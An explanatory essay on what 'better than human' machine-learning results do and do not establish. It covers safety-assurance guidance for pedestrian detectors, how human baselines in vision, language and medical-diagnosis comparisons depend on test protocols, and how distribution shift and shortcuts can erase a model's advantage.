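# Justifying confidence in machine learning that outperforms humans only under certain conditions

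## What a "better than human" result claims and leaves unproved

In machine learning, a computer fits a program, called a model, to many examples, so nobody has to write the rules by hand. Models are used to read medical scans, find pedestrians in car camera images and help run factories, and researchers often report that a model does its task better than people do. Such a report does not settle whether a hospital or carmaker should rely on the model. Assurance, a branch of safety and software engineering, deals with what else they would need to know.

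*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) opens with the statement that machine learning is now used in a range of systems with results "reported to exceed, under certain conditions, human performance", wording that had already appeared in *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems* (Picardi, Paterson and colleagues, 2020). It adds that many of these systems are safety-critical, which means that a failure can hurt people. The guidance sets out a method for gathering evidence of safety while a model is being developed. In the University of York's news item announcing it, *AAIP launches new guidance to assure the safety of machine learned components* (2021), Hawkins explained that the team produced the guidance because they had found no clear and detailed process of this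 kind.

The sentence contains two hedges. The result has been reported, which is weaker than having been shown to hold in use, and it holds under certain conditions, which are not named. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the journal paper in which the same team published its method, drops the second hedge from its opening. It describes models that "match or exceed" human experts in tasks from medical diagnosis to financial trading and the monitoring of marine life. (The marine study it cites compared an algorithm with a single "experienced human observer" at detecting blue whale calls.) The conditions return later in the paper, where Paterson and colleagues insist that a safety claim only makes sense for a particular system, in a particular role and environment, with particular hazards. The omission therefore doesn't harm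 their reasoning, but it shows how easily the qualifier drops out, even in the work of people who specialise in it.

### The claim in full

Written out, a better-than-human result has five parts:

> Model M beats people H, tested by protocol P, on measure m, over cases drawn from conditions C.

H is a particular group of people, such as radiologists, students or paid volunteers. P covers how the researchers tested them, including the instructions, the time allowed and what the people could see. The measure m is the number used to compare the humans with the machine, and C is the range of circumstances the cases came from, such as the places, the light and the equipment. Changing any one of the five produces a different claim, which may be false.

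Pedestrian detection shows how much a claim can leave out. A pedestrian detector is a model that draws a box around each person in a camera image. Khan, Nawaz and Dengel (2023) write in the abstract of *Localized Semantic Feature Mixers for Efficient Pedestrian Detection in Autonomous Driving* that their detector beats the human baseline "for the first time in the history of pedestrian detection". That gives M, but only a label for H, and the rest has to come from an older paper. They used four benchmarks (shared sets of test images with agreed measures), including Caltech, for which the usual human baseline comes from *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016). For that work, researchers asked domain experts to mark each pedestrian in the test images by drawing a line from the top of the head to the point between the feet. The experts saw single still frames, without motion,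 because most detectors of the time also worked from single frames.

Stated in full, the result is roughly that the new detector has a lower miss rate on the Caltech test images than experts who marked still frames without seeing what came before or after. This is still an achievement, since in 2016 the best detectors made ten times as many errors as the human baseline when set to find about 95% of the pedestrians. But the result doesn't cover drivers, who watch a moving scene.

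Most people see such results in headlines or on slides, which usually omit the protocol and the conditions. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues more harshly that many highly visible benchmarks do little except mislead the public into thinking AI is ever more human-like and keep outsiders from contributing. It adds that the people who promote the human-like framing are those who profit from it. That may be true in places, but lack of space is enough to explain the Caltech case, since an abstract is short and a protocol takes a paragraph to explain.

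### Where the score comes from

Paterson and colleagues describe supervised learning, the most common kind of training. Developers collect *n* pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ). Each xᵢ is an input, such as one frame of high-definition video, which is over six million numbers. Each yᵢ is a label, the right answer for that input, which a person usually supplies. Training searches for a function *h* that approximates the unknown function *f* linking inputs to right answers. An algorithm compares the answers of *h* with the labels, computes the loss, which measures how far apart they are, and adjusts the model's internal parameters to reduce the loss.

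A low loss on the training examples proves little, because a model can fit the quirks of those examples and fail on new ones. Developers therefore measure performance on a test set, which *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) defines as a dataset distinct from the training data. Picardi and colleagues ask for one more set, the verification data. A separate assurance team deliberately fills it with rare and difficult cases and keeps it from the developers until they have a final model.

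The resulting score is an average. Let *s* be 1 when the model gets a test case right and 0 when it gets it wrong. Over *N* test cases the accuracy is then

(1/N) × [s(h(x₁), y₁) + … + s(h(x_N), y_N)],

and the single number no longer shows which cases went wrong, or how many there were of each kind. Some invented figures make the point. Suppose a model is right on 99% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones, and nine-tenths of the test cases are easy. It scores 95.1%. People who get 94% on easy and hard cases alike lose to it. On a road where half the cases are hard, the same model scores 79.5% and the people still score 94%.

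A plain average also counts every mistake the same. Hawkins and colleagues point out that misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph matters less than misreading it as 70. They add that one measure is rarely enough, since a model can avoid missing things by raising false alarms, and that developers who rely too heavily on a single number are likely to produce systems that pass their acceptance tests but behave in unintended ways. Measured error also depends on how the labels were made. In one study that Hawkins and colleagues cite, the measured errors of an unchanged model for eye disease fell by 30% in relative terms when the researchers replaced labels from a majority vote of three retinal specialists with labels that the same specialists had settled by adjudication.

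The model's result is compared with a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same task, together with the way the researchers tested them. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving a large sample of people the same tasks as the AI system, with the same instructions, answer format and access to tools. It proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That sample suits a study of general ability but would be a poor fit for reading mammograms, where a hospital wants to know how the model compares with radiologists. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) also warns that human baselines can suggest a standard or average human capability, when people differ widely across abilities.

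### Two meanings of confidence

ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), a vocabulary standard for the field, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". Under this definition, a strong belief in a system, even a true one, counts as assurance only if evidence and argument support it. ISO/IEC/IEEE note that people generally want such grounds before they depend on a system, especially a complex or novel one, and that the more they depend on it, the stronger the grounds have to be. A photo album that sorts pictures by whether they contain people and a car that brakes for pedestrians might use the same detector with the same test score, but the car needs much stronger grounds for confidence.

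The standard also requires more of a claim than the five-part form does. A claim must limit the value of some property under stated conditions, the uncertainty about that value, and the length of time for which the claim applies. A better-than-human result can have all five parts and still lack limits on uncertainty and duration.

Comparison with people is still useful in assurance for setting the standard a system must meet. Paterson and colleagues suggest the careful and competent human driver as one reference for how many stop signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles. Hawkins and colleagues say that designers of a cancer-screening system should consider how well human experts perform when setting acceptable error rates. Evidence must then show that the system meets the standard in the setting where it will be used.

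Justified confidence in a model is different from the confidence score that a typical detector attaches to every box, say 0.97. The score comes from the same parameters as the box, so if training has left those parameters wrong about some kind of image, both can be wrong. The 2016 study of the Caltech images found "high confidence false positives", boxes with high scores that did not count as correct detections, and traced many of them to poor placement of the box. A confidence score can become useful evidence once someone has checked it, for example by counting how often detections with a score near 0.9 are correct. Like the other test results, that check holds for the conditions in which the tester made it.

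### A crossing 50 metres ahead

Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) work through an example in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*. A self-driving car in a British town approaches a pedestrian crossing in daylight, in variable weather. A video camera above the rear-view mirror takes 30 images a second, and a detector marks the people in them. The car must stop if somebody is crossing. Gauerhof and colleagues use this requirement for the car to derive one for the detector alone. When the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the detector must find the pedestrians who are on it or within a metre of it. It may miss a person in no more than one image in five, and it may misplace that person by no more than 50 centimetres.

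The 50 metres comes from braking. Gauerhof and colleagues assume a top speed of 60 km/h and a comfortable stop that sheds about 20 km/h each second on a damp road, and they put the stopping distance at around 50 metres. (Steady braking at that rate would take three seconds and about 25 metres, so the figure has some slack in it.)

They then trained an experimental detector on JAAD, a public collection of driving videos, and computed its log-average miss rate. This is the share of pedestrians the detector misses, averaged over a range of settings that trade misses against false alarms. The rate was 29.03% for all pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall in the image, 46.78% for those between 50 and 75 pixels, and 7.96% for unobstructed people between 100 and 200 pixels. People look smaller the further away they are, so the detector did worst on distant pedestrians, the ones a car most needs to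 find early.

### From the result to reliance

Gauerhof and colleagues made no comparison with people. If a carmaker announced a much better detector for the same crossing and reported that it outperforms people, that result might still not justify relying on the detector. The comparison could be unfair, the conditions in use could differ from those tested, there could be too little evidence, or the conditions could change without anyone noticing.

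An unfair comparison can favour either the humans or the model. The Caltech experts marked still frames, so they could not see whether somebody was walking towards the kerb, as a driver can. The protocol treats detector and expert alike, as its designers intended, but it does not represent driving well. But if the experts could study each frame for as long as they liked, they may have done better than a driver who has a second to look. Readers can judge these effects only if they know the protocol, so *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, calls for reports to give the number of people tested, their qualifications, how they were recruited, how much time they had, and any important difference between their test and the model's.

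The most common worry about a detector is that conditions in use will differ from those in its test data, as JAAD illustrates. Gauerhof and colleagues compared the dataset with the British roads they had in mind. Its footage came from North America and Eastern Europe. It contained no pelican crossings (a British type with push-button signals), no fog and nobody with an umbrella, and in most of the images the pedestrians were very close to the car. A detector could far outperform people on such images without ever having been tested on a British crossing at 50 metres. The same problem arises in medicine. Hawkins and colleagues cite a model for predicting acute kidney failure that was trained on data from a group of patients that was 93.6% male, which leaves its performance for women in doubt. Feifel (2025), in a dissertation on camera-based pedestrian detection, warns that changes in a vehicle's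 surroundings can expose weaknesses in the underlying network and lead to harmful behaviour. Khan and colleagues partly addressed this concern by testing their detector on datasets other than the one it had learned from, and concluded that it generalises well. This is the right kind of evidence, but it covers only the conditions in those other datasets.

Even when the test conditions match the road, there may be too little evidence. JAAD has only 25 videos of designated or signalised crossings. Each yields many images, but neighbouring frames show the same people in the same light, so the number of images overstates the amount of evidence. The images cover five locations, and the vast majority of the videos come from one. Limited evidence may also explain an odd result for snow. Unobstructed pedestrians of 50 to 75 pixels had a miss rate of 39.30% in snow, lower than the 46.78% for the whole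 collection. It is more likely that the few snowy clips happened to be easy than that snow helps detection. All of those clips show snow on the ground, and none show it falling.

A claim that was true when tested can become false if conditions change unnoticed. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of models that predict which intensive-care patients with COVID-19 will die. Hospitals alter their admission criteria as demand and capacity shift, so the patient population changes while the model goes on producing predictions as before. Conditions can also change more slowly, as when a car's camera lens collects scratches. An ordinary detector returns boxes and scores for a blurred image just as it does for a sharp one, and its output may not show that the image lies outside the tested conditions. Gauerhof and colleagues required their detector to keep working as its camera wore out, but they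 could not find out whether it would because they had neither images from a worn lens nor a validated way to simulate them.

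## How the people were tested

To show that a model outperforms people, researchers have to measure both, but they usually describe the human test in far less detail than the model's. Testing people requires deciding whom to recruit, how much time to give them, what they can consult and how to mark their answers. Each of these decisions changes the human score, sometimes by more than the gap between people and the model.

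### A glimpse or a long look

The cleanest evidence comes from visual question answering, in which a person or a model answers a question about a picture. For *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) began by checking what 101 papers introducing such benchmarks disclosed about their human baselines. Fifty-two papers had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of people tested. One paper mentioned a time limit, and one gave the screen resolution. The papers don't give enough detail to judge whether the tests were careful, though Kang and colleagues point out that they may have been.

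They then ran their own test, using 96 items drawn at random from each of ten benchmark sets, 960 in all. They reduced every item to two possible answers so that a guess had the same chance of being right throughout. 153 people gave 35,136 answers. The picture either appeared for 80 milliseconds, which is generally too short for the eyes to move, or stayed until the participant chose to go on. The question appeared either only after the picture or both before and after it. Together these variations made four conditions, in which the online participants scored as follows.

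| Time with the picture | Question first appears | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | after the picture | 66.9% |
| 80 milliseconds | before the picture | 68.7% |
| as long as they liked | after the picture | 75.8% |
| as long as they liked | before the picture | 81.0% |

Knowing the question in advance added 5.2 points for people who could take their time, but 1.8 for people who got only a glimpse. On one of the ten sets, people scored 24.4 points higher in the best condition than in the worst.

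Kang and colleagues gave the same items to 20 vision-language models, which take in pictures and text. Thirteen of them outscored the people who glimpsed the picture and saw the question afterwards. Six outscored the people who knew the question and looked for as long as they liked. Seven models therefore did better than people under the first condition and worse under the second, though the models themselves hadn't changed. The counts depend on which models were tested, and they don't show how the best current models compare with people. The models ranged from recent ones such as Gemini-3.8-Flash to CLIP, a design from 2021.

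A typical model of this kind receives the question together with the picture, so the slow, question-first condition is the closest match. Kang and colleagues recommend it as the standard reference but warn against treating it as the upper limit of human performance. V\*, a benchmark about small details in large images, has a published human score of 98.95%, but people in this study reached 60.6% at best on a sample of its items. They saw pictures no more than 6.7 inches wide and could not zoom in, so some of the details may have been too small to make out. A model that scores 70% on those items has outperformed people who viewed them under these restrictions.

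The answer format matters as well. For 192 items from sets that offer more than two answers, Kang and colleagues restored the original options and gave them to a separate group, 33 of the 153 participants. In the slow, question-first condition, accuracy was 73.6% with two options and 57.8% with the full list. That looks like a large loss of ability, but most of it is lost luck. Suppose people know the answer to a share *k* of the items and guess the rest. Their accuracy is then

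*k* + (1 − *k*) × *g*,

where *g* is the chance of guessing right. With two options *g* is 50%, and a score of 73.6% implies that *k* is about 47%. With the full list *g* is about 25%, and 57.8% implies about 44%. People knew nearly as much in both versions. The models lost 18 to 26 points from the same change, so anyone who sets a human score from one format beside a model's score from the other can manufacture a gap of some twenty points.

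### Who takes the test

In medicine, researchers have compared programs with doctors at reading images since at least 2002. *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Nagendran and colleagues, 2020), published in the BMJ, reviews such comparisons for deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind most image recognition. Hawkins and colleagues cite it for their sentence about exceeding human performance. The reviewers found 81 non-randomised studies, half of which used four experts or fewer. Only nine were prospective, meaning that the researchers collected cases as they arrived instead of using an archive, and only six tested the program in a real clinical setting. The reviewers judged 58 of the 81 to be at high risk of bias. Nevertheless, 61 of the abstracts stated that the program did at least as well as clinicians. The reviewers found only two published randomised trials and eight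 under way.

With four readers, one unusually good or bad doctor can shift the average a lot. Larger groups are no longer rare, at least in skin cancer studies. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Salinas, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2024) covers 53 comparisons published up to August 2022, including one with 511 readers and several with more than 100. But only 19 of the 53 were similar enough to combine, and the reviewers still call for studies in real-world settings.

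Salinas and colleagues' combined figures show that the gap between programs and doctors depends heavily on which doctors the researchers recruit. In the studies that tested generalists, the programs caught 92.5% of cancers and the doctors 64.6%. In the studies that tested expert dermatologists, the figures were 86.3% and 84.2%, which Salinas and colleagues call clinically comparable. A writer could therefore cite this review to claim either that AI is far better than doctors at spotting skin cancer or that it is about as good.

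Research on language has often tested crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, rather than experts or a cross-section of the public. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) traced how the human scores were obtained on two well-known benchmarks: SuperGLUE, a collection of ten English tasks, and SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension. At the time, the best systems beat the human baseline on six of the ten SuperGLUE tasks and on both versions of SQuAD.

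### Pay, time and marking

Pay on SuperGLUE ranged from $3.60 an hour on one task to $23.75 on others, and was undisclosed for some. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay explains part of the machines' lead on the lowest-paid task, a reading test on which people scored 91.7% and the best system 96.4%. This is plausible, but they did not test it by rerunning the task at a higher wage.

The systems' scores are better supported than the human scores because the systems answered the whole test set, while people usually answered a small sample of it. On a task of yes-or-no questions about short passages, people scored 89.0% on 100 questions, about 3% of the set. The best of the leading systems scored 92.4%, so four more correct answers would have put the people ahead.

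Some of the official answers were also wrong. One passage explains that shower gel is an acceptable substitute for shampoo, and the question is whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The official answer is "true". A careful reader loses a mark here, while a system trained on thousands of items from the same source may have learned patterns that lead it to the official answer.

The human baseline can depend heavily on how researchers combine several people's answers. For most SuperGLUE tasks, the baseline was a majority vote, often of five workers, and for one it was the average of individual scores. If five people are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, averaging their scores gives a baseline of 80%. A majority vote gives 94%, because at least three of the five must be wrong for the vote to be wrong. Real people tend to get the same items wrong, so the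 actual gain is smaller, but "human performance" can still refer to either one person or a small group.

Declerck and colleagues argue that these flaws put people at a disadvantage to the machines, and most of them do. But the majority vote favors people, and so does a filter that SuperGLUE used on six of the tasks, which admitted only workers who had scored at or above the median in a practice round. It is hard to say what the human scores would have been under one consistent protocol.

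The models in this history are out of date. In early 2023 the top systems were specialised, and ChatGPT scored 58% on a SuperGLUE task on which people scored 100%. General-purpose models have since passed experts on much harder material. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* gives about 70% for specialists on a set of PhD-level science questions and 85–88% for leading models. The criticism of the human baselines still applies. The same paper cites a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues that found small convenience samples, different test items for people and models, and no statement of uncertainty.

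Time limits obviously affect people's scores, but researchers seldom measure the effect. In one of the skin studies that Salinas and colleagues reviewed, Lucius and colleagues asked 41 general practitioners to sort images into several diagnoses. The doctors were right 27.7% of the time at first, and 17.3% in a second round that allowed 45 seconds per image. The best program was right about 77% of the time, so it beat the doctors in both rounds. If the scores had been closer, a ten-point drop from the time limit would have decided which did better.

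### What they could look up

Microsoft has tested its diagnosis system, MAI-DxO, against physicians twice, with different rules about reference material. The system has a language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a list of likely diagnoses, one picks tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one watches costs and one checks the others' work. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) tested it on 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Each case starts with two or three sentences about a patient. The physician or the AI then asks questions and orders tests, and a second program with the full case file reveals only the findings requested.

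Nori and colleagues recruited 21 physicians in the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four as hospital generalists. They typed into a chat window, with no limit on time or tests, although the researchers asked them to finish as many cases as they could. They spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case and got 19.9% right. The best physician got 41% right. MAI-DxO reached 85.5% in its most accurate and expensive configuration.

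The physicians had to work without search engines, language models or any other online source. Nori and colleagues give a good reason for this rule: the cases are on the web, so a search could have turned up the answer. In Microsoft's announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, King and Nori (2025) add that the physicians had no colleagues or textbooks either, and describe this as a fair comparison with "raw human performance". In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) object that the test took away the core resources of modern medical practice, and that 21 generalists were too few to support broad conclusions.

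The program that graded the diagnoses ran on o3, the same OpenAI model that powered the best version of MAI-DxO, so it could have been biased towards the AI's answers. Nori and colleagues therefore had physicians regrade 112 of the diagnoses, half from the AI and half from people. They reported five disagreements, and in four of them the program had been too strict. This check gives no sign of such a bias.

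In October 2026 the journal *Science* published a new version of the study, which Microsoft AI announced in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). This time some of the physicians could use textbooks and online references. The new version also added a second set of cases, from emergency departments, that were closer to everyday medicine. The 2026 scores in the table come from EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

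| Cases | What physicians could consult | Physicians | MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard journal cases, 2025 | nothing | 19.9% | up to 85.5% |
| Hard journal cases, 2026 | nothing | 22% | 83% |
| Hard journal cases, 2026 | textbooks and online references | 36% | 83% |
| More typical emergency cases, 2026 | not stated | 47% | 80% |

The AI still led in the fairer test, but its lead shrank from about 66 points to 47, nearly all because the physicians scored higher. References raised the physicians' score by 14 points, if the groups with and without them were otherwise alike. If any physicians found the published case while using references, the 36% overstates their ability and the AI's real lead is larger.

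The models and cases also changed between the two studies. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) reports that the best results came from OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, whereas the 2025 version used o3, and that much of the system's improvement came from stronger underlying models. The change in models matters less because the AI's headline score hardly moved. The emergency cases fill a gap that Nori and colleagues had acknowledged. Their 2025 cases included no patients who were healthy or had something harmless, so they could not tell how the system would do on common conditions. Physicians did much better on the emergency cases, but the AI still led by 33 points.

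News reports of the 2026 study cited results for different groups of physicians. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) says the tool is more than twice as accurate as general physicians, which matches the result for the group with references. The subheading of 박's *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (2026) says it is 3.7 times as accurate, which matches the result for the group without references.

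Neither study included specialists or teams, who normally handle cases as hard as these. Nori and colleagues ask whether such a system should be compared with one physician or a whole hospital team. The answer depends on who would use the system. The comparison with physicians who could use references is close to the right one for a rural clinic with one generalist and no specialist within reach, but a teaching hospital would learn less from it. Microsoft plans a prospective study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians. Nagendran and colleagues found few studies of this kind in 2020.

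### Which mistakes each side makes

Even in a fair test, a single accuracy figure can mislead because it counts every mistake the same, as with the misread speed limits. In *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease*, De Fauw and colleagues (2018) compared a model with four ophthalmologists and four optometrists, all specialists. From a three-dimensional scan of the eye, each had to choose between urgent referral, semi-urgent referral, routine referral and observation only. On 997 patients, the model chose wrongly 5.5% of the time, and the two best specialists 6.7% and 6.8%. These figures don't show how serious the mistakes were. A semi-urgent appointment does very little harm to a patient with a routine problem, but a patient who needs urgent treatment may lose their sight if they are only observed. De Fauw and colleagues therefore also reported which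 wrong category each reader had chosen in place of the right one, and penalised the more dangerous mistakes more heavily.

The skin-cancer review's results show how far a single figure can mislead. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that a reader catches, and specificity is the share of harmless spots that the reader correctly identifies as harmless. The programs had a sensitivity of 92.5% and a specificity of 66.5%, compared with 64.6% and 72.8% for generalists. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 spots are cancers, the programs miss about 8 cancers and raise about 300 false alarms, while the generalists miss about 35 and raise about 245. The generalists have the higher overall accuracy, 72% to 69%, although they miss more than four times as many cancers. If half of the spots are cancers, the programs have the higher accuracy, 80% to 69%. The programs are more accurate overall once cancers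 make up more than about 18% of the spots. The proportion in a test set often depends on which cases the researchers happened to collect.

### What a report of the baseline should contain

Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developers who did not test people should explain why a human baseline was unsuitable or not feasible, and offer another point of comparison. Kang and colleagues add details that matter for images, including how long the picture was visible, its size and resolution, the viewing distance, the number of participants per item and how much they agreed with one another.

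Suppose a carmaker wanted to report that its detector outperforms people at the British crossing described earlier, 50 metres ahead. Crash rates for human drivers are a different kind of baseline, which suits a whole car better than a single component. For the detector, the report would need at least the following:

- How many people took part, how the carmaker found and paid them, whether they held a driving licence, and whether it dropped anyone after a practice round.
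- What they saw, and for how long. An 80-millisecond glimpse lasts about as long as two or three frames from the car's camera. Video clips that stop at 50 metres would come closer to driving than still frames do.
- The size of the screen, the distance to it, and whether people could zoom in. A pedestrian at 50 metres may be a few dozen pixels tall.
- Whether they knew beforehand that they were looking for pedestrians, and how long they had to respond.
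- How they marked a person's position, with the same 50-centimetre tolerance that applies to the detector.
- Whether the human score is an average of individuals or a vote, and how widely the individuals differed.
- Misses and false alarms separately, on the same clips for people and detector.
- Any remaining difference between the two tests.

None of this takes much effort to write down. Kang and colleagues are releasing their experiment so that others can adapt it to new items, which should make the testing cheaper.

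### Norms for humanity, or tests of teams

Some researchers have made opposing proposals for replacing the usual baseline with a better-defined one. One group would tie scores to human populations. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes reporting the percentage of people in the sample whom the system outperforms, which is more informative than a comparison with the average. The report for the 2025 version of MAI-DxO would then say that it outperformed all 21 physicians in its study, which would make the small sample size obvious.

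*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* goes further and takes the whole world as its reference. Its method starts from test questions for which the success rate of some group is already known, such as schoolchildren in an international survey. A language model then estimates what share *p* of the world's population would get each question right, given differences in age, schooling and language. The difficulty level is

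*L* = −log_B(*p*).

With a base *B* of 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that only one in a hundred can answer is at level 2. This would put very different tests on one scale. However, it depends on a language model's estimates about billions of people nobody has tested, and so far it excludes questions that need a picture, such as those about reading mammograms or detecting pedestrians. It also wouldn't help a hospital much to learn that a model reads scans better than 99.9% of people, because every radiologist does too.

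Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that benchmarks which pit an AI alone against a person alone steer developers towards replacing people, and that researchers should instead measure what a person and an AI achieve together. They cite work by Bansal and colleagues showing that the most accurate model can lead to a worse team, because people find it hard to predict when it will fail. They concede that tests of teams are slow and expensive, and suggest three tiers: quick tests of the AI alone, then trials with simulated users, and tests with real people for systems close to deployment.

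Team tests measure how well people and a program perform together, which solo tests don't, but the team doesn't always score highest. In the timed round run by Lucius and colleagues, general practitioners' scores rose from 17.3% to 42.4% with the program's help, still far below the 77% that the program scored alone. In a study of melanoma on palms and soles by Lee and colleagues, which Salinas and colleagues also reviewed, 60 doctors scored 74.7% from the image alone, 79.0% with clinical details as well, and 86.9% with the program's diagnosis added. The program alone scored 94%. In both studies the doctors must have overruled the program in many cases where it was right. A hospital that intends to keep a doctor in charge needs the team's score, because neither solo score predicts it. Kulveit and colleagues accept that the system in a driverless car has to be tested alone, and a detector that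 triggers the brakes 50 metres from a crossing has no human to correct it.

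## Why an advantage can disappear when conditions change

A model that beats people on mostly easy cases can lose to them once hard cases become more common. Comparing their scores under each condition shows where that happens.

### Day and night

Suppose a pedestrian detector is right in 99% of daytime cases and 80% of night-time cases, while people manage 95% and 93%. (The figures are invented.) Overall accuracy is a weighted sum over the conditions in the test:

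*A* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*a*ₖ.

Here *a*ᵢ is the accuracy in condition *i* and *w*ᵢ is the share of cases from that condition, so the shares add up to 1. If *q* is the share of night cases, the detector scores 99 − 19*q* per cent and the people score 95 − 2*q* per cent.

| Share of night cases | Detector | People | Detector's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98.05% | 94.9% | 3.15 points |
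| 23.5% | 94.5% | 94.5% | none |
| 50% | 89.5% | 94% | −4.5 points |

The detector and people perform equally well when 99 − 19*q* = 95 − 2*q*, so people do better once the share of night images, *q*, exceeds 4/17, or about 23.5%. A developer who tests on 5% night images can truthfully report that the detector leads by about three points. But the detector would do worse than people for a carmaker whose customers do half their driving after dark.

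When 5% of cases occur at night, the detector makes 1.95 errors per 100 cases, and 1.00 of those happens at night, so 5% of the cases account for about half the errors. Weighting cases by how often they occur may also be wrong. More than three-quarters of US pedestrian deaths in 2022 happened in the dark, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, so a designer who wants to prevent deaths would give night cases more weight than their share of driving.

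A detector can also outperform people on average despite a terrible result in a rare condition. Suppose that 5% of cases in use come from fog, which the test left out, and that the other 95% match the test with few night images. The detector keeps its overall lead unless it trails people in fog by about 60 points. Its maker could therefore still say that it outperforms people even if it were 50 points worse than them in fog. Results for whole vehicles also vary, with robotaxi crash rates differing between cities.

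### What can shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the cases used to train or test a model and the cases it is later used on. A shift can change how often each input occurs, how often each correct answer occurs, or which answer is correct for a given input.

Covariate shift is a change in the inputs that leaves the correct answer for each input the same. For example, a person under an umbrella is still a person, but a detector trained without umbrellas may be poor at recognizing them. The change from day to night is another example.

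In label shift, an outcome becomes more or less common, but cases with that outcome look the same as before. For example, Salinas and colleagues reviewed studies comparing skin-cancer programs with generalists. At the sensitivity and specificity in that review, if 10% of the spots in a clinic are cancers, about one in four of the spots that a program flags is a cancer. If only 1% are cancers, as might happen when a health service offers the program to everyone, about one in 37 flagged spots is a cancer. The program handles each spot exactly as before, but a doctor should interpret its flags very differently because a flagged spot is much less likely to be a cancer.

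Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. In June 2020 the RECOVERY trial found that dexamethasone, a steroid, cut deaths among ventilated COVID-19 patients by about a third. A model trained on that spring's patients would have kept predicting the old death rate for people with the same age, blood results and oxygen levels, while a doctor could have learned of the change from the news.

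Each kind of shift needs a different check. A component that detects unfamiliar inputs could flag the umbrella, but it would not flag the COVID-19 patients, because their measurements look normal for their condition. Detecting that the relation between measurements and outcomes has changed requires new outcome data.

Human performance also changes with conditions, sometimes in the model's favour. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Researchers who fill a test with cancers to save time may therefore overestimate how well the same radiologists would do in screening, where cancer is rare. A model that only matches the radiologists on such a test could outperform them in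 practice if its own detection rate does not fall.

### Shortcuts

When conditions change, a model often loses more accuracy than people do because it has learned a shortcut, a pattern that gives the right answers in the training data for reasons that don't hold elsewhere. Developers usually set aside part of the same dataset for testing, so the shortcut works there too and an ordinary test seldom exposes it.

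In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) measured how well a model could score just by recognizing where an X-ray was taken. They pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai, a New York hospital where 34% of the images showed pneumonia, with a collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where about 1% did. They used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia above a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gave 0.861.

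A network trained on the pooled images scored 0.931 on new images from the same two sources and 0.815 on images from a third, Indiana University. Other networks could identify which hospital system an image came from more than 99.9% of the time, partly by using the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient, which differ between hospitals. The drop on the Indiana images suggests that a large part of the 0.931 came from recognising the hospital rather than signs of disease, though it is hard to say how much.

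Such a model might well beat radiologists in the hospitals that supplied its training data. One of the best-known claims to have beaten radiologists was made for CheXNet, a 2017 program that outperformed them at detecting pneumonia in the NIH images. Chari, Abdelmageed and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Decision-Making*, list only internal validation for it, meaning tests on the collection it had learned from. A comparison with radiologists on those images could hardly have revealed a shortcut, though this doesn't prove that CheXNet relied on one.

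The usual remedy is external validation, which means testing a model on data from places, times or populations not used to build it. In *Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making*, Santos and Amorim-Lopes (2025) looked for externally validated cancer models whose developers had also measured whether they helped clinicians. They found 56 studies among 4,023 abstracts, but they included only leading journals, so the true number is higher. They report that few developers of these models had tested them across countries and ethnic groups.

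### Equal scores, different models

Models can also fail under shift without relying on any identifiable shortcut. Many functions fit the training data about equally well, and which one the model learns can depend on chance, such as its random starting parameters. These functions give similar outputs on familiar cases but different outputs on others. D'Amour, Heller, Moldovan and colleagues (2020) call this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*.

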